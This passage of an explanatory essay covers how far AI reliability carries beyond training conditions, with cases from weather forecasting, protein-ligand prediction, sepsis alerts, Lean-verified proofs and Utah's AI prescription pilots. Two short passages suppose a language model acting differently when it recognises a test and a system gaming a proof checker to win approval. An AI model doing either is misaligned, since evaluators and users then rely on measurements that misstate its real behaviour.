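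Removing strong cyclones from one ocean did much less harm. Networks trained without strong Pacific cyclones still predicted that every Pacific test storm would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 they did about as well as networks trained on the complete data. Networks trained without strong Atlantic cyclones did fairly well in the Atlantic, but that test was easier because only about 9% of the cyclones removed in the global cut were Atlantic ones.

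Storms outside the tropics often have pressures just as low, and all the networks had been trained on many of them, but this didn't help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to differences in the physics of the two kinds of storm. Heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while contrasts between warm and cold air drive the others, so wind and pressure are related differently.

The researchers ran the experiment on one model, which they chose partly because it was cheap to train. They expect the result to apply to newer models that learn in a similar way, but nobody has repeated the full experiment on any of them.

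### Learning from storms elsewhere

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai, dropping an average of 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours over a square 100 kilometres wide. The highest such figure for that area in the training data of three leading AI weather models was 33 millimetres. Two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, still predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The third, FuXi, predicted less than 33 millimetres five days ahead but 44 one day ahead.

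*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model could do this. It could *extrapolate* from weaker storms in the same place, or *translocate*, applying what it learned from equally strong storms of the same type in other places. Many such storms occurred elsewhere in the northern hemisphere.

To find out which it was, they trained GraphCast further on altered data in which no storm of this type outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai unchanged. The model still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 millimetres.

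They take this as causal evidence for translocation, but it is weaker than the evidence from the cyclone experiment because they altered the strong storms in the training data instead of removing them. In the altered data, even very wet air yields only 30 millimetres in such storms, so a model that could extrapolate would also have learned this false pattern.

GraphCast badly underestimated the five heaviest rainfalls of this type between 2020 and 2023. About 90 to 100 millimetres fell each time, but its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60, even though its training data included a storm with 126 millimetres. So a model can do badly even on events within its training range if they are rare enough. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the error to the tendency of such networks to smooth out small-scale detail, which is a different problem from a lack of examples.

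### Broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, using every place where the weather broke a local record. AI models were mostly better than the leading physics-based forecast on temperature overall, but worse on records for heat, cold and wind. The further the temperature exceeded the old heat record, the more the AI models underestimated it, as if something capped their forecasts.

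Two papers from October 2026 show that much of this came from the type of forecast. The AI models in that study were trained to give a single figure, the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38 °C or 42 °C. The average is 40 °C. If we look only at the days that broke the record, a forecast of 40 °C will seem 2 °C too low every time, even though it gives the correct average.

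Newer AI models avoid the problem by producing an ensemble, which is a set of possible outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested these models on heat records over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than anything in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9% to 16%, but the corrected version gave records too much probability, and the AI models still beat it on scores that also penalise false alarms.

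In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) raised the threshold in steps to two local standard deviations beyond the old record. For heat forecasts two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record and 55% to 62% better at the highest threshold.

The second pair of figures is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 cases of heat passed the highest threshold, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble gave such heat a probability about eight times as high as it should have been, and the AI models did better mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases themselves, three of the four AI models did worse than the ensemble. All four did better than the ensemble on the extreme cold events that happened, and the results for wind were mixed.

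These tests refute the claim that AI models generally fail when weather exceeds local records. But as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, record weather in one place can resemble ordinary weather in another, so the tests don't show that the models extrapolate.

### A hurricane model in use

The strongest evidence from actual use is the record of Google DeepMind's cyclone model. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, through September 6, 2026, the model predicted the paths of storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than any other publicly available model. Its five-day path forecasts were up to 30% better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, and its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones.

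This doesn't conflict with the cyclone experiment, in which the model was tested on new storms but its training data included storms of the same kind and strength. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained the model on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 cyclones. For each test year, they retrained it on data through the end of the previous year. On cyclones from 2023 and 2024, its average error in position five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the leading physics-based ensemble.

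The database also solved a problem that can look like a failure to extrapolate. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI model trained only on global weather data predicted the paths of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did, but underestimated their strongest winds. The training data, ERA5, understates those winds because its grid is too coarse to resolve them, so even a model that reproduced the data perfectly would get them wrong. With the database added, DeepMind's three-day wind speed forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model.

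DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, had the smallest errors overall but jumped about from one run to the next. The official forecast moved steadily and, according to former Hurricane Center branch chief James Franklin, settled on the right track sooner. The weakness in DeepMind's forecasts bears on safety, because if a noon forecast is right but the six o'clock run conflicts with it, the noon forecast could rather easily have been wrong.

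### Drugs and proteins

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. *Co-folding models* such as AlphaFold 3 jointly predict the protein's shape and the position of the drug molecule, or ligand. They do very well on standard tests. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* cites a success rate of 80.5% for AlphaFold 3 on one benchmark, rising to 93.2% when the model is given the pocket's location. But the test cases may resemble the training data. A benchmark called Runs N' Poses scores 2,600 protein–ligand pairs by their similarity to the training data, and *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) summarises the result as models largely memorising ligand positions.

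Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026), in *MIRAGE* (not the study of the same name that removed images from benchmarks), tested how this affects predictions of *affinity*, how tightly a ligand binds. They sorted proteins by how many related structures a public database held. For a model called Nesso-1, the correlation between predicted and measured affinity (where 0 means the predictions are no guide) rose from about 0.1 for proteins with no related structures to about 0.5 for those with more than 300.

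A much simpler model, never trained on relatives of the protein being tested, had an accuracy that hardly depended on how many relatives the protein had. On proteins from families with five or fewer structures, it beat Nesso-1, with a correlation of 0.41 to 0.32. A drug company that chose its model by overall accuracy could therefore choose the worse one for a new target.

A further test suggests that co-folding models do more than memorise protein families. When Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues ran the model Boltz-2 on single protein sequences, it placed the ligand correctly for 2% of 50 unfamiliar proteins and 66% of 50 familiar ones. They then added the sequences of related proteins from other organisms, which show which parts of a protein evolve together. Success rose to 46% on the unfamiliar proteins and stayed at 66% on the familiar ones. Much of the apparent failure on unfamiliar proteins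 was therefore due to a lack of information that the model could use.

Another way to test for memorisation is to change a familiar protein so that the old answer becomes wrong. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* altered the parts of the pocket that hold the ligand, or parts of the ligand, so that the two should no longer fit. The models tended to leave the ligand where it was, even if that meant overlapping atoms or repelling charges, though they sometimes moved it partway out. Like the swapped X-rays, this comes close to testing sensitivity, and the models often failed.

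How much such errors matter depends on the claim the prediction is meant to support. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* recalls that structures from AlphaFold 2, an earlier model that predicts only the protein, seemed less useful than laboratory structures for reproducing known ligand positions. But when researchers used both kinds of structure to search for new ligands, each led to a similar number of ligands, of similar quality.

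### Can the models tell when they are wrong?

A chemist studying a new protein can't look up the right answer, so it would help if a model's confidence fell when its predictions were less reliable. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic et al., 2026) examined seven models that had each made 25 predictions for every protein–ligand pair. When some of the 25 were right and some wrong, choosing the one with the highest confidence succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random.

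Agreement among the 25 predictions was a better guide. To score it, Broster and colleagues measured the distance from the ligand's position in each prediction to its three closest matches among the others, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and counted any distance above 2 as 2. If the average of those three distances is $a$, the prediction contributes $1 - a/2$, and the score is the average contribution of all 25. A prediction whose three closest matches are 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 ångströms away contributes 0.67, and one with no match within 2 ångströms contributes nothing. The score distinguished pairs with a correct top prediction from the rest with an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for the models' confidence, and it also did better than measures of similarity to the training data.

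That last result is useful to anyone who has to judge a single output. Similarity to the training data shows whether a case is new, but agreement seems to be a better guide to whether the newness matters. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, because a model can produce the same wrong position 25 times, just as ten mole classifiers can all respond to the ruler.

### Altered questions and signals of truth

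Reasoning problems allow very precise tests, because researchers can change one rule or detail and leave everything else alone. These results date quickly, and many well-known failures come from models that nobody uses any more. The best models of late 2026 correctly answered nearly all of the short altered questions in *Humanity's First Exam* on a single try. Altering an easy question therefore no longer usually makes them fail, though they still get some variants wrong. The questions were designed to be easy for people, so the result doesn't extend to long or specialised problems.

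The internal signals that researchers use to tell whether a model treats a statement as true have a more mixed record. Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes that worked on plain statements failed on negated ones. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) traced this to two separate directions in a model's internal activity. One marks true statements whether or not they are negated, while the other reverses under negation. A probe trained only on plain statements picks up a mixture of the two. Bürger and colleagues trained a probe on both kinds of statement and separated the directions, and it was right about 94% of the time, including on topics it hadn't trained on.

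Transfer between tasks is harder. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect a model's errors on one set of questions and tested them on others. The probes generally transferred poorly, except between tasks that required similar skills, such as recalling facts. They concluded that models have several signals of truth rather than one universal signal. Both studies used fairly small models from 2024 or earlier. If the conclusion holds for current models, a probe's success on geography gives little reason to trust it on arithmetic.

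### A sepsis warning after installation

Hospitals sometimes learn how reliable a system is only after installing it. The American company Epic sold hundreds of hospitals a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of stays. Only about 12% of the alerts were correct.

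A later paper, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), suggests one reason. The program's apparent accuracy depended heavily on which predictions were counted. It did well over the whole stay, but little better than chance on predictions made before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis. The program seems to have picked up on what doctors did, such as ordering tests, which is an excellent guide to who has sepsis. But doctors who order those tests already suspect sepsis, so they don't need the warning.

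Like the chest drain in an X-ray, this cue was present in the records but missing in the cases where the output would have been most useful. Conditions differed from training at the moment someone needed the answer, even when neither the hospital nor the patient was unusual. Epic has since revised the program and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, so these figures describe the earlier version.

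### Does a better score carry over?

The system with the better test result is often also better in the buyer's own setting, as buyers usually assume. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found a similar regularity for many models and several kinds of shift, including new satellite images and new wildlife cameras. When they plotted accuracy in the new setting against accuracy in the old one, on suitably rescaled axes, the models fell close to a straight line.

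Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when neural networks' accuracy under new conditions is linearly related to their accuracy under training conditions, the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows nearly the same line. An assessor can therefore measure agreement on unlabelled photographs and use it to estimate how far accuracy will fall. This works only where the linear relationship for accuracy holds, which is hard to confirm without labels.

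There are clear exceptions. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation for images of tissue from different hospitals. The Covid-19 networks had almost identical scores on their own data but quite different ones elsewhere. The cyclone networks performed alike on global weather but differed on Category 5 storms. The ranking of affinity models reversed on unfamiliar protein families. In most of these cases, the old test had too few examples that would have distinguished the models, or it rewarded something useless in the new setting.

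Even a perfect linear relationship between classifiers' accuracy in training conditions and their accuracy elsewhere gives only a ranking and an expected drop. The best of ten classifiers may still not be reliable enough for the hospital that buys it.

### When a system can recognise a test

All of these results depend on the system treating test cases as it would treat the same cases in use. That is a safe assumption for the mole classifier, which gives the same answer to the same photograph wherever it comes from. It is less safe for a language model that can detect signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar question format. If the model behaves differently when it detects these signs, the test measures its reliability under observation, and adding more questions won't correct the figure. A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so recognition alone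 doesn't discredit a good result, but the result then needs other support, such as cases drawn from ordinary use or checks on outputs that people have already relied on. The hurricane forecasts have this support because experts scored the same forecasts that forecasters were using.

### Which kinds of novelty matter

Distance from the training data alone is a poor guide to whether a system will be reliable. Two models forecast Dubai's rainfall well even though it was nearly double the local maximum, but the sepsis program failed on ordinary hospital patients.

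The systems mostly remained reliable in a new place or at a new date when the same process was at work and the training data included events of similar strength from elsewhere. This was true of cyclones in another ocean, the storm in Dubai and the 2026 hurricane season, and may be true of many of the heat records.

Reliability in training did not carry over when an event was stronger than anything of its kind in the training data, though the best evidence for this comes from one older model. It also did not carry over when a familiar cue no longer indicated the same answer, as with the altered binding pockets, or was not yet available, as with the sepsis warnings. In the adaptation bound, the altered pockets correspond to a large $\lambda$.

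It is hard to decide beforehand what counts as the same process. A winter storm over the North Atlantic is closer in air pressure to a Category 5 cyclone than a weak tropical cyclone is, yet learning about winter storms didn't help. Meteorologists could explain why, because they know what drives each kind of storm. The hospital abroad needs similar knowledge about moles. If its patients' melanomas grow and look like those in the training photographs, the move may be like a move to another ocean. If they have a form of the disease that the photographs never included, a good record on the common forms is very little evidence that the system will recognize it.

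## Warranting outputs that training conditions do not cover

Suppose the patients at the hospital abroad do have a form of melanoma that the classifier's training photographs never included. The doctors can still check an output by other means, use a system that gives no answer in unfamiliar cases, or collect results until they have a record of the classifier's accuracy on these patients. If they can do none of these, they can withhold belief.

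### Checking the output itself

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. Success on easier problems would have been weak evidence that Claude had solved this one, and the proof's 17 million lines were too many for people to vouch for it by reading. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) compares it with the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which has about 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years.

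But Alpöge's proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step against the rules of logic. A day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The checker applies the same rules to every theorem. Nobody trained it on examples, so it has no training environment that a new theorem could fall outside.

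A good check can turn even a lucky guess into something people can know. Let $p$ be the share of a generator's proposals that are right, and $f$ the share of wrong proposals that the checker passes. If the checker passes every right one, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose 500 of 10,000 proposals are right, and the checker passes all 500. If it also passes 0.1% of the 9,500 wrong ones, or about 10, then about 98% of accepted proposals are right. If it instead passes 10% of the wrong ones, or 950, then about 34% of accepted proposals are right.

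| | Checker passes 0.1% of wrong proposals | Checker passes 10% of wrong proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of proposals are right | 98% | 34% |
| 0.5% of proposals are right | 83% | 5% |

The bottom row shows what could happen if the generator did much worse on unfamiliar problems. The generator's record still matters unless $f$ is close to zero. For a Lean proof, $f$ is extremely small, so the warrant comes almost entirely from the checker.

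Measuring $f$ on ordinary errors and then allowing a generator unlimited attempts would be a mistake. If a checker passes 0.1% of wrong proposals, 1,000 independent wrong attempts have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A system that has learned to seek a grader's approval might get wrong proposals through more often by looking for faults in the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had such a fault.

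The people who checked the Riemann proof used more than one program. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks on Claude's own work, but the verdicts came from the checkers, and dozens of other people compiled the proof too.

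### Does the formal statement mean what people intended?

A checker can establish that a proof proves a formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement is the right one. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but allows the numbers to be zero. This version is false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement but would reject any attempted proof.

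The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already had a formal statement of it, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described. Experts had vetted that statement, and nobody had written it to suit Alpöge's proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that the statement he proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.

In a harder case, the company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and considers the strongest evidence for the statement to be that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence that the statement is correct, because a careless misstatement is often false and so has no proof.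 But a misstatement can also be true and much too easy to prove. If the definition of a simple group were so strict that no group met it, any claim about all simple groups would be true.

Sometimes the formal proof is of a different theorem. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its recent theorems, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper contains a claimed proof of an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the code's main theorem is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily believe the conjecture because of a check that didn't cover it.

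Few subjects have a checker like Lean. For moles the nearest equivalent is a biopsy, which is slower and leaves a scar. Hospitals would normally biopsy the moles that the classifier labels "melanoma" and send the other patients home. If the classifier labels the unfamiliar melanomas harmless, the patients who have them will be sent home without a biopsy to check the label.

### Tools that check nothing

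AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in steps, often call other programs, or tools, and build on the results. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that passing a claim through a tool does not by itself give the claim more warrant. They define a claim's warrant as observations and the rules that lead from them to the claim. A step adds warrant only if it brings in new observations or new rules that someone has validated independently.

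In their main example, an agent asks a "risk expert" tool about a task, and the tool answers "high risk". The tool is just another language model. The agent's software nevertheless records the answer as an observation, as it would record a sensor reading, and the agent bases its recommendation on it. Romanchuk and Bondar call this *semantic laundering*. They would have software label each tool by what it does:

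- *Observers*, such as sensors and database queries, report on the world.
- *Computation tools*, such as sorting programs, transform existing observations.
- *Generators*, such as language models, produce new claims, which the software should never count as observations.

They also argue that circular justification is inevitable when software ignores these differences, however good the models are. One model's claims help settle the status of another model's claims of the same kind.

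Relabelling a guess doesn't improve it, but how much a generator's verdict is worth depends on its record. Suppose a claim from one model has a 5% chance of being true, and tests show that a second model approves all of the first model's right claims and only 10% of its wrong ones. The second model's approval then raises that chance to 34%, whatever type of tool it is. Human referees also make claims about other people's claims, and their reports can still be worth having.

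The argument is more persuasive outside the conditions of training. Two models that learned from much the same text may make the same mistakes about a case the text didn't cover, and then the 10% no longer applies. If the second model passed 90% of the first one's mistakes, its approval would raise the chance that the first model's output is true only from 5% to 5.5%. That is barely better than bootstrapping, in which a gauge's own readings are used as evidence that the gauge is reliable.

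A genuine check can also go out of date. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026), an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. It checks her draft application and records that the draft is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft, but it doesn't justify submitting the new one. A hospital's biopsy results go out of date in the same way when it installs a new version of its classifier.

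### Letting the system abstain

A system that can't check its answers may still be able to withhold some of them. Conformal prediction does something similar by returning several possible answers. A simpler method is to refer difficult cases to a person.

The earlier example with two types of mole shows a drawback this can have. The classifier is wrong about 2% of type A moles and 30% of type B. If it refers every type B mole to a doctor, then among 1,000 patients at the old clinics, it refers 100 and makes 18 mistakes about the other 900. At the new hospital, where 80% of moles are type B, it refers 800 and makes 4 mistakes about the other 200. Its answers are 98% accurate in both places, but it answers for 90% of patients at the old clinics and only 20% at the new hospital.

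Whether patients benefit from abstention depends on how accurately doctors diagnose the referred cases. Without abstention, the classifier would make 244 mistakes at the new hospital. If the doctors misdiagnose 15% of type B moles, abstention reduces the total to 124. If they misdiagnose 35%, it raises the total to 284, and the referred patients have also had to wait.

The system also depends on training to recognise which cases to refer. If it mistakes a tenth of the type B moles for type A, it answers 80 cases it should have referred and gets about 24 of them wrong. It then makes 28 mistakes in 280 answers, an error rate of 10% instead of 2%. If it meets a type of mole it has never encountered, it might fail to refer every one.

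Fixed rules depend less on the system's own estimate of how difficult a case is. Utah has let the company Legion use AI to renew some psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. Doctors who know the drugs can write such rules without any data on the AI. But the rules cover only dangers that somebody thought of, and the AI still has to detect that a patient is suicidal.

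Some unnecessary refusals are unavoidable. Alglave and Cousot consider a safeguard that approves an action only if it would be acceptable in every situation consistent with the system's observations. They prove that such a safeguard can approve every acceptable case only if situations it can't distinguish always call for the same decision. Suppose two patients give identical answers on a form that has no question about pregnancy, and one of them is pregnant. If the drug is dangerous in pregnancy, a safe system must refuse it to both. Adding the question would let the system approve the drug for one of them, which no cleverer rule for the old form could do.

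### Building a record in the new setting

When people can't check every output indefinitely, they can check the early ones and use the results to decide how far to trust the rest. Utah is trying this with another company, Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. The AI chooses from preapproved treatments based on facial images and structured clinical data (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). It can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne, which keeps the environment of use narrow.

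In Utah's pilot of an AI that issues initial prescriptions, a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes by itself, and a physician reviews its decisions daily. This second stage lasts until the 500th patient according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, but covers 500 patients according to ASCO AI in Oncology. After this stage, physicians check a sample each week.

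In the opening stage, a patient's prescription has a doctor's judgment behind it, so its warrant doesn't depend on the AI's record. Later prescriptions do depend on that record, and a record of 100 cases isn't very strong. If the AI's prescriptions deserved rejection 3% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance of treating 100 patients without a rejection. So a perfect score would only give reasonable confidence that the true rate was below 3%. A perfect score over 500 patients would lower that limit to 0.6%, provided the patients were alike and the AI hadn't changed.

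To pass Legion's pilot, the system needs physicians to agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions, which they review before the prescriptions go out, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first test but almost no chance of passing the second. Most of the statistical evidence therefore comes from prescriptions that patients have already received.

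These figures measure agreement with physicians, not whether the treatment was right, and the physicians are not always independent. Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team that oversees its pilot. In an older Utah pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, and the company's own physicians supplied the early results. These mostly showed agreement, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the state has started an independent review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) responds to a letter from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board about that pilot.

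Weekly samples are useful mainly for noticing change. Suppose the AI's error rate rises from 2% to 10% and a physician reviews 20 cases a week. The next sample has a 12% chance of containing no errors, and one or two errors might not cause much alarm.

Utah's officials have since drafted a law that distinguishes checking an output from checking a record. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that "meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Sampling, checking afterwards, and review by a clinician with too little time or information wouldn't count. Only the opening stage of Nolla's pilot could include meaningful review, but the draft would still allow the later stages under a special agreement with the state. That seems reasonable, since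 a sample can justify trust in a process even if no one has checked a given patient's prescription.

Utah's permission is weaker evidence of reliability than patients might assume. The state's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), says that it isn't an endorsement. It also covers only the services in Nolla's proposal, so the company can't use it to treat other conditions based on its record with acne.

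### When a user learns that a case is unusual

Even when a system has a good record in the right setting, a user may learn something about one case that the record doesn't cover. Suppose nobody has tested the classifier on tattooed skin. It labels a mole "benign", and the dermatologist then notices that the mole is partly under a tattoo.

Epistemologists call this an *undercutting* defeater, because it removes a reason for the belief without being evidence that the belief is false. A biopsy showing cancer would be a *rebutting* defeater. The difference affects how far the dermatologist should change their mind. In the earlier example, 2% of all patients had melanoma, but only 0.2% of those with a "benign" output did. If the tattoo makes the output worthless, the dermatologist should go back to estimating the risk at about 2%, adjusted for anything they can see for themselves, rather than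 conclude that the mole is probably a melanoma.

Not every unusual feature of a case is a defeater. A patient's rare surname is no reason to doubt the classifier, because surnames have nothing to do with how it works or how melanomas look. If the dermatologist can't tell whether a difference matters, it seems best to stop relying on the output until someone has checked. A test on tattooed patients might show that the classifier handles them well, which would restore the output's support.

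How readily users should set an output aside also depends on how they combined it with their other evidence in the first place. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts two views. On the *replacement* view, which he calls AI preemptionism, the output of a recognised authority should take the place of the user's own reasons. The argument for this is that if the system is more reliable than the user, any compromise between them will probably lower accuracy. On the *total evidence* view, which Lange prefers, the output is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. He thinks users should normally defer to a system that has a well-established advantage, but should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

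- The question is outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Suppose the classifier is right 95% of the time and the dermatologist, working alone, 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the classifier is the one that is right in

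$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} \approx 83\%$$

of cases. When they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. Both views tell the dermatologist to accept the classifier's diagnosis in a disagreement. But a dermatologist who has replaced their own judgment will be 95% confident either way, while one who weighs all the evidence will be less confident when the two disagree and may order a biopsy.

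The best argument for replacement is that people may weigh evidence badly. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people making decisions with AI assistance did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. A dermatologist who overruled the classifier in every disagreement would be right only 80% of the time, so always deferring to the classifier could work better in practice than applying a good method poorly.

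That argument works only where the classifier has its advantage. The replacement view also limits deference to a particular domain, so under both views the dermatologist may set aside an output about a kind of melanoma the classifier has never been tested on. The two views differ on new evidence within the domain. If the classifier works only from a photograph, its output can't reflect that the mole doubled in size last month, and it would be strange to tell the dermatologist to ignore this. It is much harder to know what information a language model's output reflects. Lange adds that users may wrongly assume that a successful system has already accounted for their reasons.

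Utah's draft law contains something like a rule about defeaters. It presumes that a clinician who acts on a mistaken output has met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient's lawyer could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. This leaves open how hard a clinician has to look, such as whether they must examine the skin, without which they would not find the tattoo.

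If the doctors abroad can't check an output and have no record to fall back on, they should withhold belief in it rather than believe the opposite. Alglave and Cousot's framework distinguishes the two by allowing a claim to be supported, refuted, both or neither, and a lack of support for "benign" isn't support for "melanoma". While withholding belief, the doctors can still biopsy the moles they are unsure about. If they keep the results, including those for moles the classifier called benign, they will start to learn how often it is right about their own patients.
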